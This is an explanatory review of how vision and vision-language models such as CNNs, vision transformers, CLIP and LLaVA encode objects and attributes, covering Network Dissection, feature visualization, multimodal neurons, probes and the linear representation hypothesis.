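# How vision and vision-language models represent objects and attributes, and how far those representations can be explained

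## What vision models compute, and what it means to represent an object or an attribute

Vision models are neural networks that take an image as input and produce the name of the main object, a score for how well a caption fits, or a written answer to a question. A network turns the pixels into long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and doesn't store the image as a list of objects with properties. If its output differs between a red car and a blue one, the difference must be encoded somewhere in those numbers. Researchers who study these representations try to find where it is encoded and in what form. They ask whether the encoding is compositional, meaning that the network encodes a new scene by combining parts it also uses for other scenes. They also ask how much of a model's behaviour a description of its encoding can explain, which is harder to show.

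### One picture in four models

A computer stores a 224-by-224-pixel picture of a red square beside a blue circle as about 150,000 numbers, three for each pixel (its red, green and blue intensities).

A convolutional classifier slides small filters across this grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its learned weights and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a channel. One filter might give large sums along vertical edges, so its channel would show the left and right sides of the square. Later layers run filters over the channels of earlier ones, so they can respond to corners, curves and eventually whole shapes. Because the network applies the same filter at every position, moving the square moves the pattern in the channel without otherwise changing it. Near the end, the network averages each channel over the image, and a last layer converts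 the averages into one score per class. The list of numbers at any one layer is the network's *activation* for the picture. Each coordinate is a *unit*, or neuron, which in a convolutional network means one channel.

The vision transformer divides the image into patches instead of sliding filters over it. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) uses squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 196 patches for a picture of this size. A learned linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector (768 numbers long in the paper's smallest model), and the network adds a second learned vector that depends on the patch's position. The sums are the *patch tokens*. The network also processes an extra vector, the class token, whose final value serves as a summary of the whole image. In the example, some patch tokens cover the red square, others cover the blue circle,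 and most cover background.

Each layer then does two things to every token. In the attention step, the layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token. The dot product of one token's query with another's key sets how much of the other's value flows into the first, so a patch in one corner of the square can take in information from the opposite corner. Several such operations, or heads, run side by side. After that, a small two-layer network (an MLP) processes each token separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, the arithmetic for a token's vector *z* is

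z′ = z + attention(z), then z″ = z′ + MLP(z′).

Each layer adds to a token's vector instead of overwriting it. The vector at a late layer is therefore the sum of the original patch embedding and everything the layers have added since, so researchers can ask which part of the sum carries "red". Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that little knowledge of images is built into the design. Every layer of a convolutional network uses neighbourhood structure, whereas a vision transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations between patches from data. The architecture doesn't mark which patches belong to the square, so a trained model that carries this information must have learned it.

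Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP, which adds language to vision, in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, a design called a *dual encoder*. Each encoder outputs a single vector, an *embedding*, and the model compares the two by cosine similarity, the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 when they point the same way. To classify a photograph, CLIP embeds it and the name of every candidate class, then picks the name whose embedding is closest to the image's. CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark this way, without using any of the 1.28 million training examples that ResNet-50 had needed. The design is limiting for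 the example picture because the square, the circle, their colours and their arrangement all have to fit into one vector, and the text encoder has to produce a similar vector from the words alone.

From here on, a *vision-language model* (VLM) means a model that feeds the output of a vision encoder into a language model, which then writes text. LLaVA, the model in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), has the simplest design. It multiplies each patch vector from CLIP's image encoder by a learned matrix, the projector, to give it the same length as the language model's word vectors. The resulting *image tokens* enter the language model in a sequence with the words of the question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the patch vectors in the similar Qwen2.5-VL as joining the context "like the embedding of any other token". If the question is "What colour is the square?", attention inside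 the language model has to move the relevant information from the image tokens to the position where the model produces the answer.

In Qwen3-VL, a newer VLM, information about the colour of the square may pass from the vision encoder to the language model in several places. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one image token, and extra connections that carry features from three depths of the vision encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes the later Qwen3.5 as natively trained on interleaved text, images and video. Experiments on activations need access to a model's internals, so they mostly use open models like these, often the smaller ones. Their results apply to the strongest commercial systems only by analogy.

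### What the training asks for

Two networks with identical layers can end up with different representations, because they learned to do different things. Four training objectives come up again and again in comparisons:

- Class labels: the network sees a photograph and has to output the category that a person assigned to it, typically one of the 1,000 in ImageNet.
- DINO self-distillation: as Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, set it up, a student network has to match the output of a teacher network on a different crop of the same image, where the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's own.
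- CLIP image-text matching: the two encoders have to give high cosine similarity to the real pairs in a batch and low similarity to all the wrong pairings, about a billion of them in a batch of 32,768.
- MAE masked reconstruction: in the method of He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, the network sees a quarter of the patches and has to predict the pixels of the rest.

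It is tempting to read off from this list what each model will represent. A caption may well mention "red", a class label rarely does, and a network can't fill in the missing patches of the square without getting the colour right. But such guesses are unreliable. No one gave DINO any object outlines, and Caron and colleagues nevertheless found that attention from its class token traces the boundaries of objects, more clearly than in transformers that learned from labels. (Many later experiments use its successor, DINOv2.)

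### Objects, attributes, relations

A *concept* is a property that a person can name and label in images, such as "dog", "red" or "striped". An *attribute* is a concept that describes an object's colour, shape, material or texture. A *relation*, such as "beside" or "holding", connects objects. It often has a direction, since a square to the left of a circle makes a different picture from a circle to the left of a square.

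Objects are harder to define. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) defines an object as a combination of values, one for each property in a fixed set. If the properties are colour and shape, the example picture contains the objects (red, square) and (blue, circle), and a scene is just a list of such objects. This definition leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by an object. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition and acknowledges its limits. No two objects can share every feature, so identical twins have to differ at least in location. Whether something counts as a feature or an object also depends on the level of description. "Human" can be a feature alongside "chimpanzee", or an object with features such as "bipedal". Any finding about how a model represents objects therefore depends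 on a list of properties that an experimenter chose beforehand.

### Three meanings of "represents"

Saying that a vision transformer represents the redness of a square may mean that the information can be decoded from the model's activations, that the activations store it in a simple form, or that the model uses it. People often move from one of these claims to another, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

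Decoding is the least demanding test of whether a model represents an attribute. Researchers train a small classifier, a *probe*, on frozen activations and check whether it can recover an attribute such as "red". Success shows that the information is still present at that layer, which may be a modest result because the pixels already contained it. Uselis and colleagues trained a probe on an image encoder with random, untrained weights, and it still identified the objects in a scene with 71% accuracy, compared with 96% for CLIP. Failure is also hard to interpret, because the probe may simply have been too weak. Huang and colleagues measure the information that a representation *Z* carries about which objects are present, *O*, as the drop in uncertainty I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z), where H is entropy. They prove that a probe's expected loss is never lower than H(O | Z), so a probe gives only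 a lower bound on the information.

The claim about simple form is stronger. The form usually proposed is a *concept direction*, a vector along which the presence of red increases, so that a weighted sum of the units is enough to read it out. Simplicity matters because the next layer itself computes weighted sums and dot products. If only a large, specially trained network can recover the colour from an activation, it is doubtful that the rest of the model can use it.

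Showing that a model uses the information in an activation requires an intervention. One changes the part of the activation that supposedly carries "red", for example by swapping in the corresponding part from a picture of a green square (*activation patching*), and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Without such a test, it remains possible that no later computation uses the information. CLIP comes close to this situation. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) could decode which colour belongs to which object from CLIP's embeddings, even though its image-text matching hardly reflects this information.

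In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested all three claims about one piece of information, whether two patches belong to the same object. A probe on DINOv2 was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different objects". A probe that multiplied the two patch vectors together did clearly better than one that only took weighted sums, so the information is encoded in a fairly simple but quadratic form, much like the dot products in attention. When they removed the signal from the activations, the model did worse on downstream tasks. Each of these results could have been different without changing the other two.

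### Compositionality and the binding problem

A compositional representation needs reusable parts and a rule for combining them. "Red" should contribute the same thing to the encoding of a red square as to that of a red circle. The rule also has to work on new combinations. If the training data had red squares and blue circles but no red circles, the rule should still produce an activation that later layers process correctly as a red circle. A conjunctive representation, as *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) calls it, instead has a separate code for every combination. For objects with three properties of 50 values each, a conjunctive scheme needs 125,000 codes, while a compositional one can use 150 parts and a rule. Experimenters test for the rule by leaving some combinations out of the training data. Koishigarina and colleagues split their data so that no pairing of attribute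 and object appears in both the training and the test set, which means a probe that had only memorized pairings would fail.

Combining reusable parts can lose information about how they go together, and addition is the simplest example. If a picture of a red square beside a blue circle is encoded as v(red) + v(square) + v(blue) + v(circle), a picture of a blue square beside a red circle has the same encoding. Such an encoding is a *bag of concepts*, a record of which colors and shapes are present that doesn't include which color belongs to which shape.

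A system that registers colours and shapes separately must also represent which colour belongs to which shape. This is called the binding problem, and it comes from research on human vision. *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) proposed that people register features such as colour and orientation automatically and in parallel across the visual field, but need focused attention, directed at one location at a time, to join them into objects. In one experiment, six people searched for a target among up to 30 letters. When a single feature identified the target (a blue letter, or an S), each additional letter added about 3 milliseconds to the search. When the target was a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, search time rose linearly with the number of letters, at a rate that suggested a scan of about 60 milliseconds per letter. The theory also predicts that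 without attention, features may be combined wrongly, producing "illusory conjunctions". In an example from the Association for Psychological Science's *Mind in a Bind*, a report on a lecture by Treisman, people who have to concentrate on black digits on either side of coloured letters sometimes report a coloured digit.

The parallel with vision models is limited because attention in a transformer is a weighted sum over all tokens at once, which has little in common with attending to one location at a time. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) argues that illusory conjunctions should be expected in VLMs too, because they have no step that selects a location. However, each patch token in a vision transformer initially holds colour and position together, so at the input only the patches themselves remain to be bound. Binding errors can arise later,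 when the network combines many patches into one summary or when a language model has to pick out one object's attributes from many image tokens.

### The image sets

Ordinary photographs are poor material for testing any of this, because attributes and objects come in habitual pairs. Fire engines are red, and a model that reports a red one may never have looked at the colour. Uselis and colleagues know of no real-world dataset with every combination that their tests need. Researchers therefore move back and forth between artificial scenes, where they control everything, and photographs, where they can check whether a finding survives:

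- CLEVR has computer-rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours on a plain background.
- PUG:SPARE, which Koishigarina and colleagues made, has photorealistic renderings of twelve kinds of animal in eight colours; in the set that it extends, colour went together with left or right position, which gave models a shortcut.
- CUB has photographs of 200 species of bird, with labels for attributes such as wing colour and bill shape.
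- COCO has photographs of everyday scenes, with captions and object outlines.
- ADE20K has photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes in which annotators outlined and named the objects, so that one can look up which object a patch belongs to.

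## Single neurons as detectors of objects and attributes

The simplest place to look for "dog" or "red" in a network is a single unit. If one channel has high values wherever an image shows a dog and low values everywhere else, it can be used to detect dogs without training a probe. Researchers first found such units by looking at the images that activated them most, but this is impractical for thousands of units and relies heavily on the viewer's judgment. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to measure how closely a unit matches a concept.

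### Network Dissection

The method needs images in which the concepts are already marked. Bau and colleagues merged five collections, ADE20K among them, into a set called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and eleven colours. Most of the labels are exact to the pixel. The procedure for one unit of a convolutional network is then:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation map, the coarse grid of values in its channel.
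2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image by interpolation, and mark the pixels where the value is above the threshold.
4. For each concept, compute the *intersection over union* (IoU) of the marked pixels M and the pixels L that carry the concept's label, counted over the whole image set: IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|.
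5. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and count it as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

Suppose the images have 10 million pixels in total and 100,000 of them show dogs. The threshold marks 0.5% of the pixels, which is 50,000. If 20,000 of those lie on dogs, the union is 50,000 + 100,000 − 20,000 = 130,000, and the IoU is 20,000 / 130,000, or about 0.15. This is above the cutoff of 0.04, so the unit counts as a dog detector, although most of its marked pixels lie on something else. A unit with every marked pixel on a dog would only reach 0.5, because the threshold leaves half of the dog pixels unmarked. A unit at the cutoff has about 5,800 of its marked pixels on dogs, or 12%, which is more than eleven times the 1% expected by chance.

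An extended version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, breaks the units of AlexNet down by layer. AlexNet is an early convolutional classifier, trained here to recognize scenes such as kitchens and coasts. The table counts the units for which people wrote a description that other raters then accepted:

| Kind of concept | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
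|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Object part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Interpretable, of all units | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

Colour and texture dominate the early layers, and objects dominate the late ones. Network Dissection's automatic labels were worse than human descriptions, especially in the early layers. In layer 1, raters accepted the automatic label for 37% of the interpretable units and the human description for 82%. In layer 5, the figures were 71% and 91%.

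Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, dissected a deeper scene classifier, VGG-16, with a threshold of 1% and a segmentation model in place of human outlines. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Unit 150 detected aeroplanes, although the training labels named only scenes, such as "hangar" and "runway". A threshold on this unit alone separated aeroplanes from other ImageNet objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy (chance is 50%). Its IoU with aeroplanes was only 9%, so a unit with a low IoU can still be a useful detector.

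Zhou and colleagues found the largest number of distinct concepts in ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more distinct concepts than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because recognizing a kitchen requires recognizing several objects. The self-supervised methods of the time, which predate DINO and MAE, produced many texture units and few object units. A network trained to colour in grey photographs had almost no colour units, which makes sense, since its input had no colour.

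### Are units special?

A unit is one axis of activation space, and a unit that matches "dog" would be unremarkable if most other directions in that space were detectors too. To test this, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation *Q* to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaces each unit with a random weighted sum of all of them, and dissected the result. The rotated units matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units.

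The rotation doesn't remove any information, because the next layer can undo it exactly by multiplying by the inverse of *Q*. Zhou and colleagues also retrained the upper layers of the network, once on the original activations and once on rotated ones, and got 51.9% and 51.7% accuracy. So concepts are concentrated in individual units more than the task requires. Evidence from batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, supports the same conclusion. The technique greatly reduced the number of detectors but barely changed accuracy (50.5% instead of 50.0%).

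The test shows that units match concepts better than random directions do. It doesn't rule out that a carefully chosen direction, which combines several units, might detect dogs better than any single unit does.

### Whether the network uses its detectors

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, a philosophical critique of this literature, Freiesleben (2023) sets two conditions for saying that a unit represents a concept. The unit must be active when the concept is present, and removing the unit must remove the concept's contribution to the prediction. He thinks the evidence for both is weak. Even the best example units that Bau and colleagues show reach an IoU of only about 30%. In ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only about a quarter of the labelled concepts match any unit, while as many as 37 units match "airplane".

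The arithmetic above somewhat weakens the first complaint, since the threshold caps the IoU of any concept that covers much more than 0.5% of the pixels. The missing three quarters of the concepts are a bigger problem for the idea that networks store concepts in single units. Some of them may not be useful for the task, and others may be spread over several units. Bau and colleagues expected this spreading from the start, but their method can't detect it.

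On the effects of removing units, Freiesleben relies on *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), which found that removing a single unit had little effect on overall accuracy but lowered accuracy on the classes that depended on it by about 8% on average. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm. This is a guess, and experiments that removed sets of units gave different results. The VGG-16 scene classifier could tell ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy. When Bau and colleagues set the four most important units in its last convolutional layer to zero, that accuracy fell to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, close to chance, while accuracy over all 365 scene classes hardly changed. When they kept only those 20 of the layer's 512 units, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. The other classes showed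 the same pattern.

The four units for ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues chose them by how much removing them reduced accuracy on the class and looked at their labels afterwards, so the experiment leaves open whether the snow unit, for example, matters *because* it detects snow. Their test on an image generator is closer to what Freiesleben wants. They removed 20 units that matched "tree" from a network that generates pictures of churches. More than half of the tree pixels disappeared, and the network filled in the buildings behind them. Activating door units added doors where a window had been but not in the sky.

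A network also doesn't need selective units to perform well. Freiesleben cites experiments by Leavitt and Morcos in which discouraging units from specializing in single classes during training sometimes improved accuracy, and forcing them to specialize reduced it.

### Feature visualization and circuits

Network Dissection can only find concepts that are in its image set. *Feature visualization* is not limited to a fixed set of concepts. It starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise a unit's activation, until the image activates the unit very strongly. A person then looks at the image and says what it shows.

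Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, combined such images with an analysis of the weights between units. They studied InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet) and made three deliberately speculative claims: that networks consist of understandable features, that the weights connect these features into understandable *circuits*, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Their best case, which has more support than most claims about units, is a family of curve detectors in an early layer, each of which responds to curves of one orientation. Feature visualizations show curves, and so do the photographs that activate the units most. Rotating such a photograph lowers one unit's activation and raises that of the next in the family. The weights show how each detector adds up shorter curve segments along its length. Olah and colleagues also set weights by hand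 according to this explanation, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals.

Later in the network, one unit detects cars by combining windows at the top of its receptive field with wheels at the bottom. This is literal composition, because the unit's weights encode how separate parts must be arranged. For dog heads, the network has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, which inhibit each other over several layers before a later unit responds to both.

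The next layer, however, has no unit that detects only cars. The weights spread the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this *superposition* and suggest that it saves units, because later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear in the same place. The result is *polysemantic* units, which respond to several unrelated concepts. One of them responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its visualizations contain whiskers and shiny bonnets rather than a feature that cats and cars share. Connections between such units make circuits hard to interpret, because a single weight between two units with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

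### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

The units of a scene classifier mostly match things with a typical look. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found units that respond to more abstract concepts in the last layers of a convolutional version of CLIP. One unit responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, in costume or drawn. Others respond to a region of the world, an emotion, a famous person or an art style. OpenAI, where the team worked, described most of the units as readily interpretable.

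These units also help explain how the model fails. A unit for finance responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", so writing dollar signs over a photograph of a dog can make CLIP classify the photograph as a piggy bank. The researchers predicted this error from what the unit responds to, which is at least some evidence that the model uses the unit. Even a handwritten note in the scene can cause this kind of error.

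CLIP can often recognize that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, so Goh and colleagues also looked for a San Francisco unit. They couldn't find one, or a plausible combination of units for "California" and "city", and suspected that the information lies along some direction or in a more complicated form. This is the same gap as the missing three quarters in ResNet, except that CLIP demonstrably has the information.

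### Logical formulas as labels

Some units that look polysemantic may only have been mislabeled. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the overlap score of Network Dissection but allowed labels that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They found these labels by beam search, adding one concept at a time and keeping the ten best candidates at each step.

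The original method labels unit 106 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of length ten that includes pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields raises the IoU to 0.17. The unit evidently responds to sports grounds, for which the image set had no single word. Averaged over all units, the IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination and 31% were polysemantic.

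These numbers are hard to interpret. A longer formula will rarely fit worse than a shorter one, so some of the increase comes from flexibility alone, and an overlap of 0.099 still leaves most of the area unexplained. People also judged whether each formula was "meaningful". "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" counts as meaningful because all three have vertical rails, but a reader who didn't notice the rails might have called the unit polysemantic.

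Later work has improved parts of the method. Because of the threshold, each label describes only the unit's highest activations, so La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divide the activations into several ranges and find a formula for each. Beam search can miss the best formula, and checking every formula in Mu and Andreas's setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) introduces a search that is guaranteed to find the best one. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses a model to outline whatever concepts the user types, so the labels no longer depend on what annotators marked.

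### What people can predict from a visualization

A feature visualization can look convincing and still misrepresent what a unit responds to in photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this by adding a small circuit to a network, with a classifier that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images produced during visualization. The circuit passes on the signal of a feather unit when the input is a photograph and that of a doughnut unit when it is synthetic. Visualizing the new unit therefore produces a doughnut, even though the unit ignores doughnuts in photographs. Changing every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1 this way lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

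Networks like this are built deliberately, so it matters more whether ordinary networks also process visualizations differently from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on the class units in the last layer of an unmodified Inception-V1, where it is known what each unit should detect. If a visualization of "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same earlier units as photographs of cats do. It didn't in the first two thirds of the layers, where its activations were about as similar to those for photographs of aeroplanes or pizza as to those for photographs of cats. The similarity to cat photographs rose only in the last third.

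They also prove a limit on how well a unit's activations can be predicted from visualizations, which show where its activation is highest. If the activation ranges from 0 to 1, guessing 0.5 for every image is never off by more than 0.5. For neural networks in general, no method that predicts activations from the most and least activating inputs can guarantee a smaller error, because for any unit there could be another with the same two extremes on which the prediction is off by at least half the range. Even knowing that the function is convex doesn't help. This is a worst-case result, and real units may be far better behaved. The sanity check also covers only units in the last layer. Neither result undermines the case for the curve detectors, where visualization was one of seven arguments.

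*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people understand units from such images, using more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine models. Participants saw images that strongly activated a unit and images that hardly activated it, then picked which of two new photographs activated it more. They were right about 80% of the time for every model when the example images were photographs, and less often when they were feature visualizations. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. None had units that were easier to understand than GoogLeNet's.

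The 80% accuracy also overstates how well people could predict the unit's behaviour, because the two test photographs came from the extreme ends of its activation range. When Zimmermann and colleagues used photographs with slightly less extreme activations (the 99th percentile), accuracy dropped sharply, and with feature visualizations it was close to chance. People had learned what the images that activate the unit most strongly look like, but that knowledge is of little use for predicting its response to most other images.

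Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this test. They repeated it for two of the models but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which carry almost no information. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, apparently by working out what the unit does not respond to. Relative to these baselines, the transformer scores higher than ResNet-50, which reverses the original order.

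Colin and colleagues therefore used a task with no answer options to eliminate. Participants see examples of a feature and then click on the place in a new photograph where they expect it to be active. A supervised vision transformer, ViT-B, scored 86, where 50 is chance. Models of similar size scored lower, with 79.7 for CLIP, 79.6 for DINOv3, 71.4 for SigLIP (a relative of CLIP) and 71 for DINOv2. A model's performance on other tasks didn't predict its score, which confirms the older finding that better models don't automatically become easier to understand. Unlike in the earlier work, however, how a model was trained made a clear difference. Features that are active in a small area were also easier to understand, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable link between the two for single units. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, because Colin and colleagues tested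 features from sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into parts meant to have one meaning each.

Participants were most confident about DINOv2, whose features they located worst. That is a warning for anyone who labels units by looking at them.

### Automated descriptions

Since about 2022, language models have taken over much of the work of labelling neurons. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes the shift from fixed concept lists to systems like MAIA, an agent that looks at the images that activate a neuron most strongly, generates or edits images, and writes a description of the neuron.

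*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler loop. A language model receives a list of concepts with the unit's average activation for each, and proposes a new concept. An image generator makes five pictures of it, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. The loop repeats ten times, and then the language model tries to summarize the highest-scoring concepts. For one unit, the first guess was "pool table", and the loop arrived at "weightlifting", which activated the unit more strongly.

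The usual test for such labels is *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark that generates images of the proposed concept and checks whether they activate the unit more than control images do. LINE's labels pass 97% of these comparisons for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, while two earlier methods reach 87% and 88%. For the self-supervised DINOv3, LINE reaches 94%, compared with 76% for earlier work. Part of this lead may arise because LINE searches for concepts whose generated images activate the unit, which is almost what the benchmark measures.

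Zaigrajew and colleagues also report a harder test, which correlates each unit's activation with SigLIP's similarity score for how well the unit's label fits each image. The average correlation was about 0.08 for ResNet-50 and about 0.03 for DINOv3. One shouldn't expect values near 1, because SigLIP's score is a crude measure and a unit for a rare concept is inactive on most images. Still, a label can pass nearly every comparison on generated pictures and predict very little about the unit's activation on ordinary ones. The same problem appeared three years earlier in the human experiments with less extreme images.

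The word "unit" no longer refers only to single neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) applies it to any single number that a network computes from its input, including weighted sums of neurons, and *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) evaluates its labels on ResNet channels and on sparse-autoencoder features from CLIP.

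## Directions in activation space: reading concepts out and testing whether the model uses them

A concept with no unit of its own may still have a direction, as Goh and colleagues suspected for San Francisco in CLIP. A direction is a vector *v* with one entry per unit, and its dot product with an activation vector, *v* · *a*, is a weighted sum of the units' activations. A single unit is the special case in which one entry is 1 and the rest are 0. A layer has at most a few thousand units but infinitely many directions, so finding one that fits a concept on some set of images is fairly easy. Showing that the direction means the same thing on other images is harder, and showing that the model uses it is harder still. Evidence of use is weakest from probes and strongest from swapping activations between images.

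### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, networks encode concepts as directions and combine them by addition. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write an activation as

a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

where each *d* is a vector of length 1 that stands for a concept people would recognize, and each *z* is the strength of that concept in the input. They add three conditions:

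- There are many more concepts than units.
- Any two directions are nearly orthogonal, so their dot product is never larger than some small number δ.
- Only a few of the strengths differ from zero for any one input.

The last two conditions make the first one workable. If there are more directions than units, they can't all be orthogonal, and every active concept slightly changes the readings of the others. Suppose 20 concepts are active at strength 1, one of them is "red", and δ is 0.02. The dot product of the activation with the red direction is 1, plus or minus at most 19 × 0.02 = 0.38. Without red, it would be at most 0.4 even if 20 other concepts were active. A threshold of 0.5 separates the two cases, but it would no longer reliably separate them if hundreds of concepts were active at once.

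Chiaburu and colleagues point out that an activation could meet all three conditions and still break down into directions that mean nothing to a person. A match with human concepts therefore needs separate evidence. People also use the name for the much weaker claim that one particular concept has a direction. Most of the experiments below test this weaker claim, one labelled concept at a time, whereas dictionary learning is used to look for all the directions at once.

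### Linear probes

A linear probe for "red" computes

p(red) = σ(w · a + b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

where σ turns any number into a probability. Training changes only *w* and *b*, so that activations from images with something red get high probabilities and the others get low ones. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new images. An attribute with several values, such as colour, needs one *w* and one *b* per value, and the probe picks the value with the highest score. The vector *w* is then a candidate for the concept direction.

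A probe's high accuracy means little without a baseline, and one common baseline is a second probe trained on randomly shuffled labels. Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, used this control on eight VLMs. Their toolkit, VLM-Lens, extracts activations from any layer of 16 open VLMs and their variants. They gave each model CLEVR scenes with questions such as what colour a small cylinder is, given that it is made of the same material as the big brown object. They averaged the activations over all input tokens and trained a small nonlinear probe to predict the answer. The probe was almost perfect for many kinds of question on Qwen2-VL-7B and MiniCPM-o. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it was only slightly better than the shuffled control, although the difference was mostly statistically significant. Colour was the easiest attribute to decode across the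 models. The control is limited because memorizing random labels doesn't help a probe answer new questions. It therefore mainly shows the accuracy expected from guessing, and the probe itself might still be computing part of the answer.

An untrained network is a more demanding control. Uselis and colleagues' probe did fairly well even on one, and Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found the same effect for separate attributes in *What shapes feature representations?*. Each of their images showed one object with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. Colour was perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, and shape and texture were decodable well above chance. A probe that decodes colour perfectly from a trained network may therefore show nothing about what the network learned. Training the network to classify one attribute made that attribute easier to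 decode, unless it was already at ceiling, and made the irrelevant attributes harder to decode, though they stayed above chance.

The third control is to hold out some combinations of object and attribute from training and test on those. A probe for "red" trained only on red fire engines may have learned to detect fire engines. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes the same problem in language models, where a probe for grammatical categories can succeed by recognizing individual words. In their classification tasks, Hermann and Lampinen tested colour on squares, triangles and circles, none of which appeared in the training images. Koishigarina and colleagues applied the same control to probes by splitting their data by pairings.

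*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) notes that some researchers favour simple probes and others the most accurate one, and reports results for both kinds. A linear probe can't do much computation, so its success is better evidence of how the information is encoded. A nonlinear probe comes closer to measuring all the information present. With either kind, low accuracy could mean that the information is missing or that the probe failed to find it. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) compared linear probes trained on very few examples with the VLM's own answers, each time with four options. The probe was right about colour 55% of the time and about material 64% of the time, while the model scored 90% on both. The colour was clearly in the image tokens, but the probe hadn't seen enough examples to find it. For object names, the probe did slightly better than the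 model, with 87% against 82%.

### Information that a model doesn't use

Even a probe that passes every control can read information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. Later layers in a transformer don't have to erase what earlier layers have written, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes such information as "leftover" from earlier processing.

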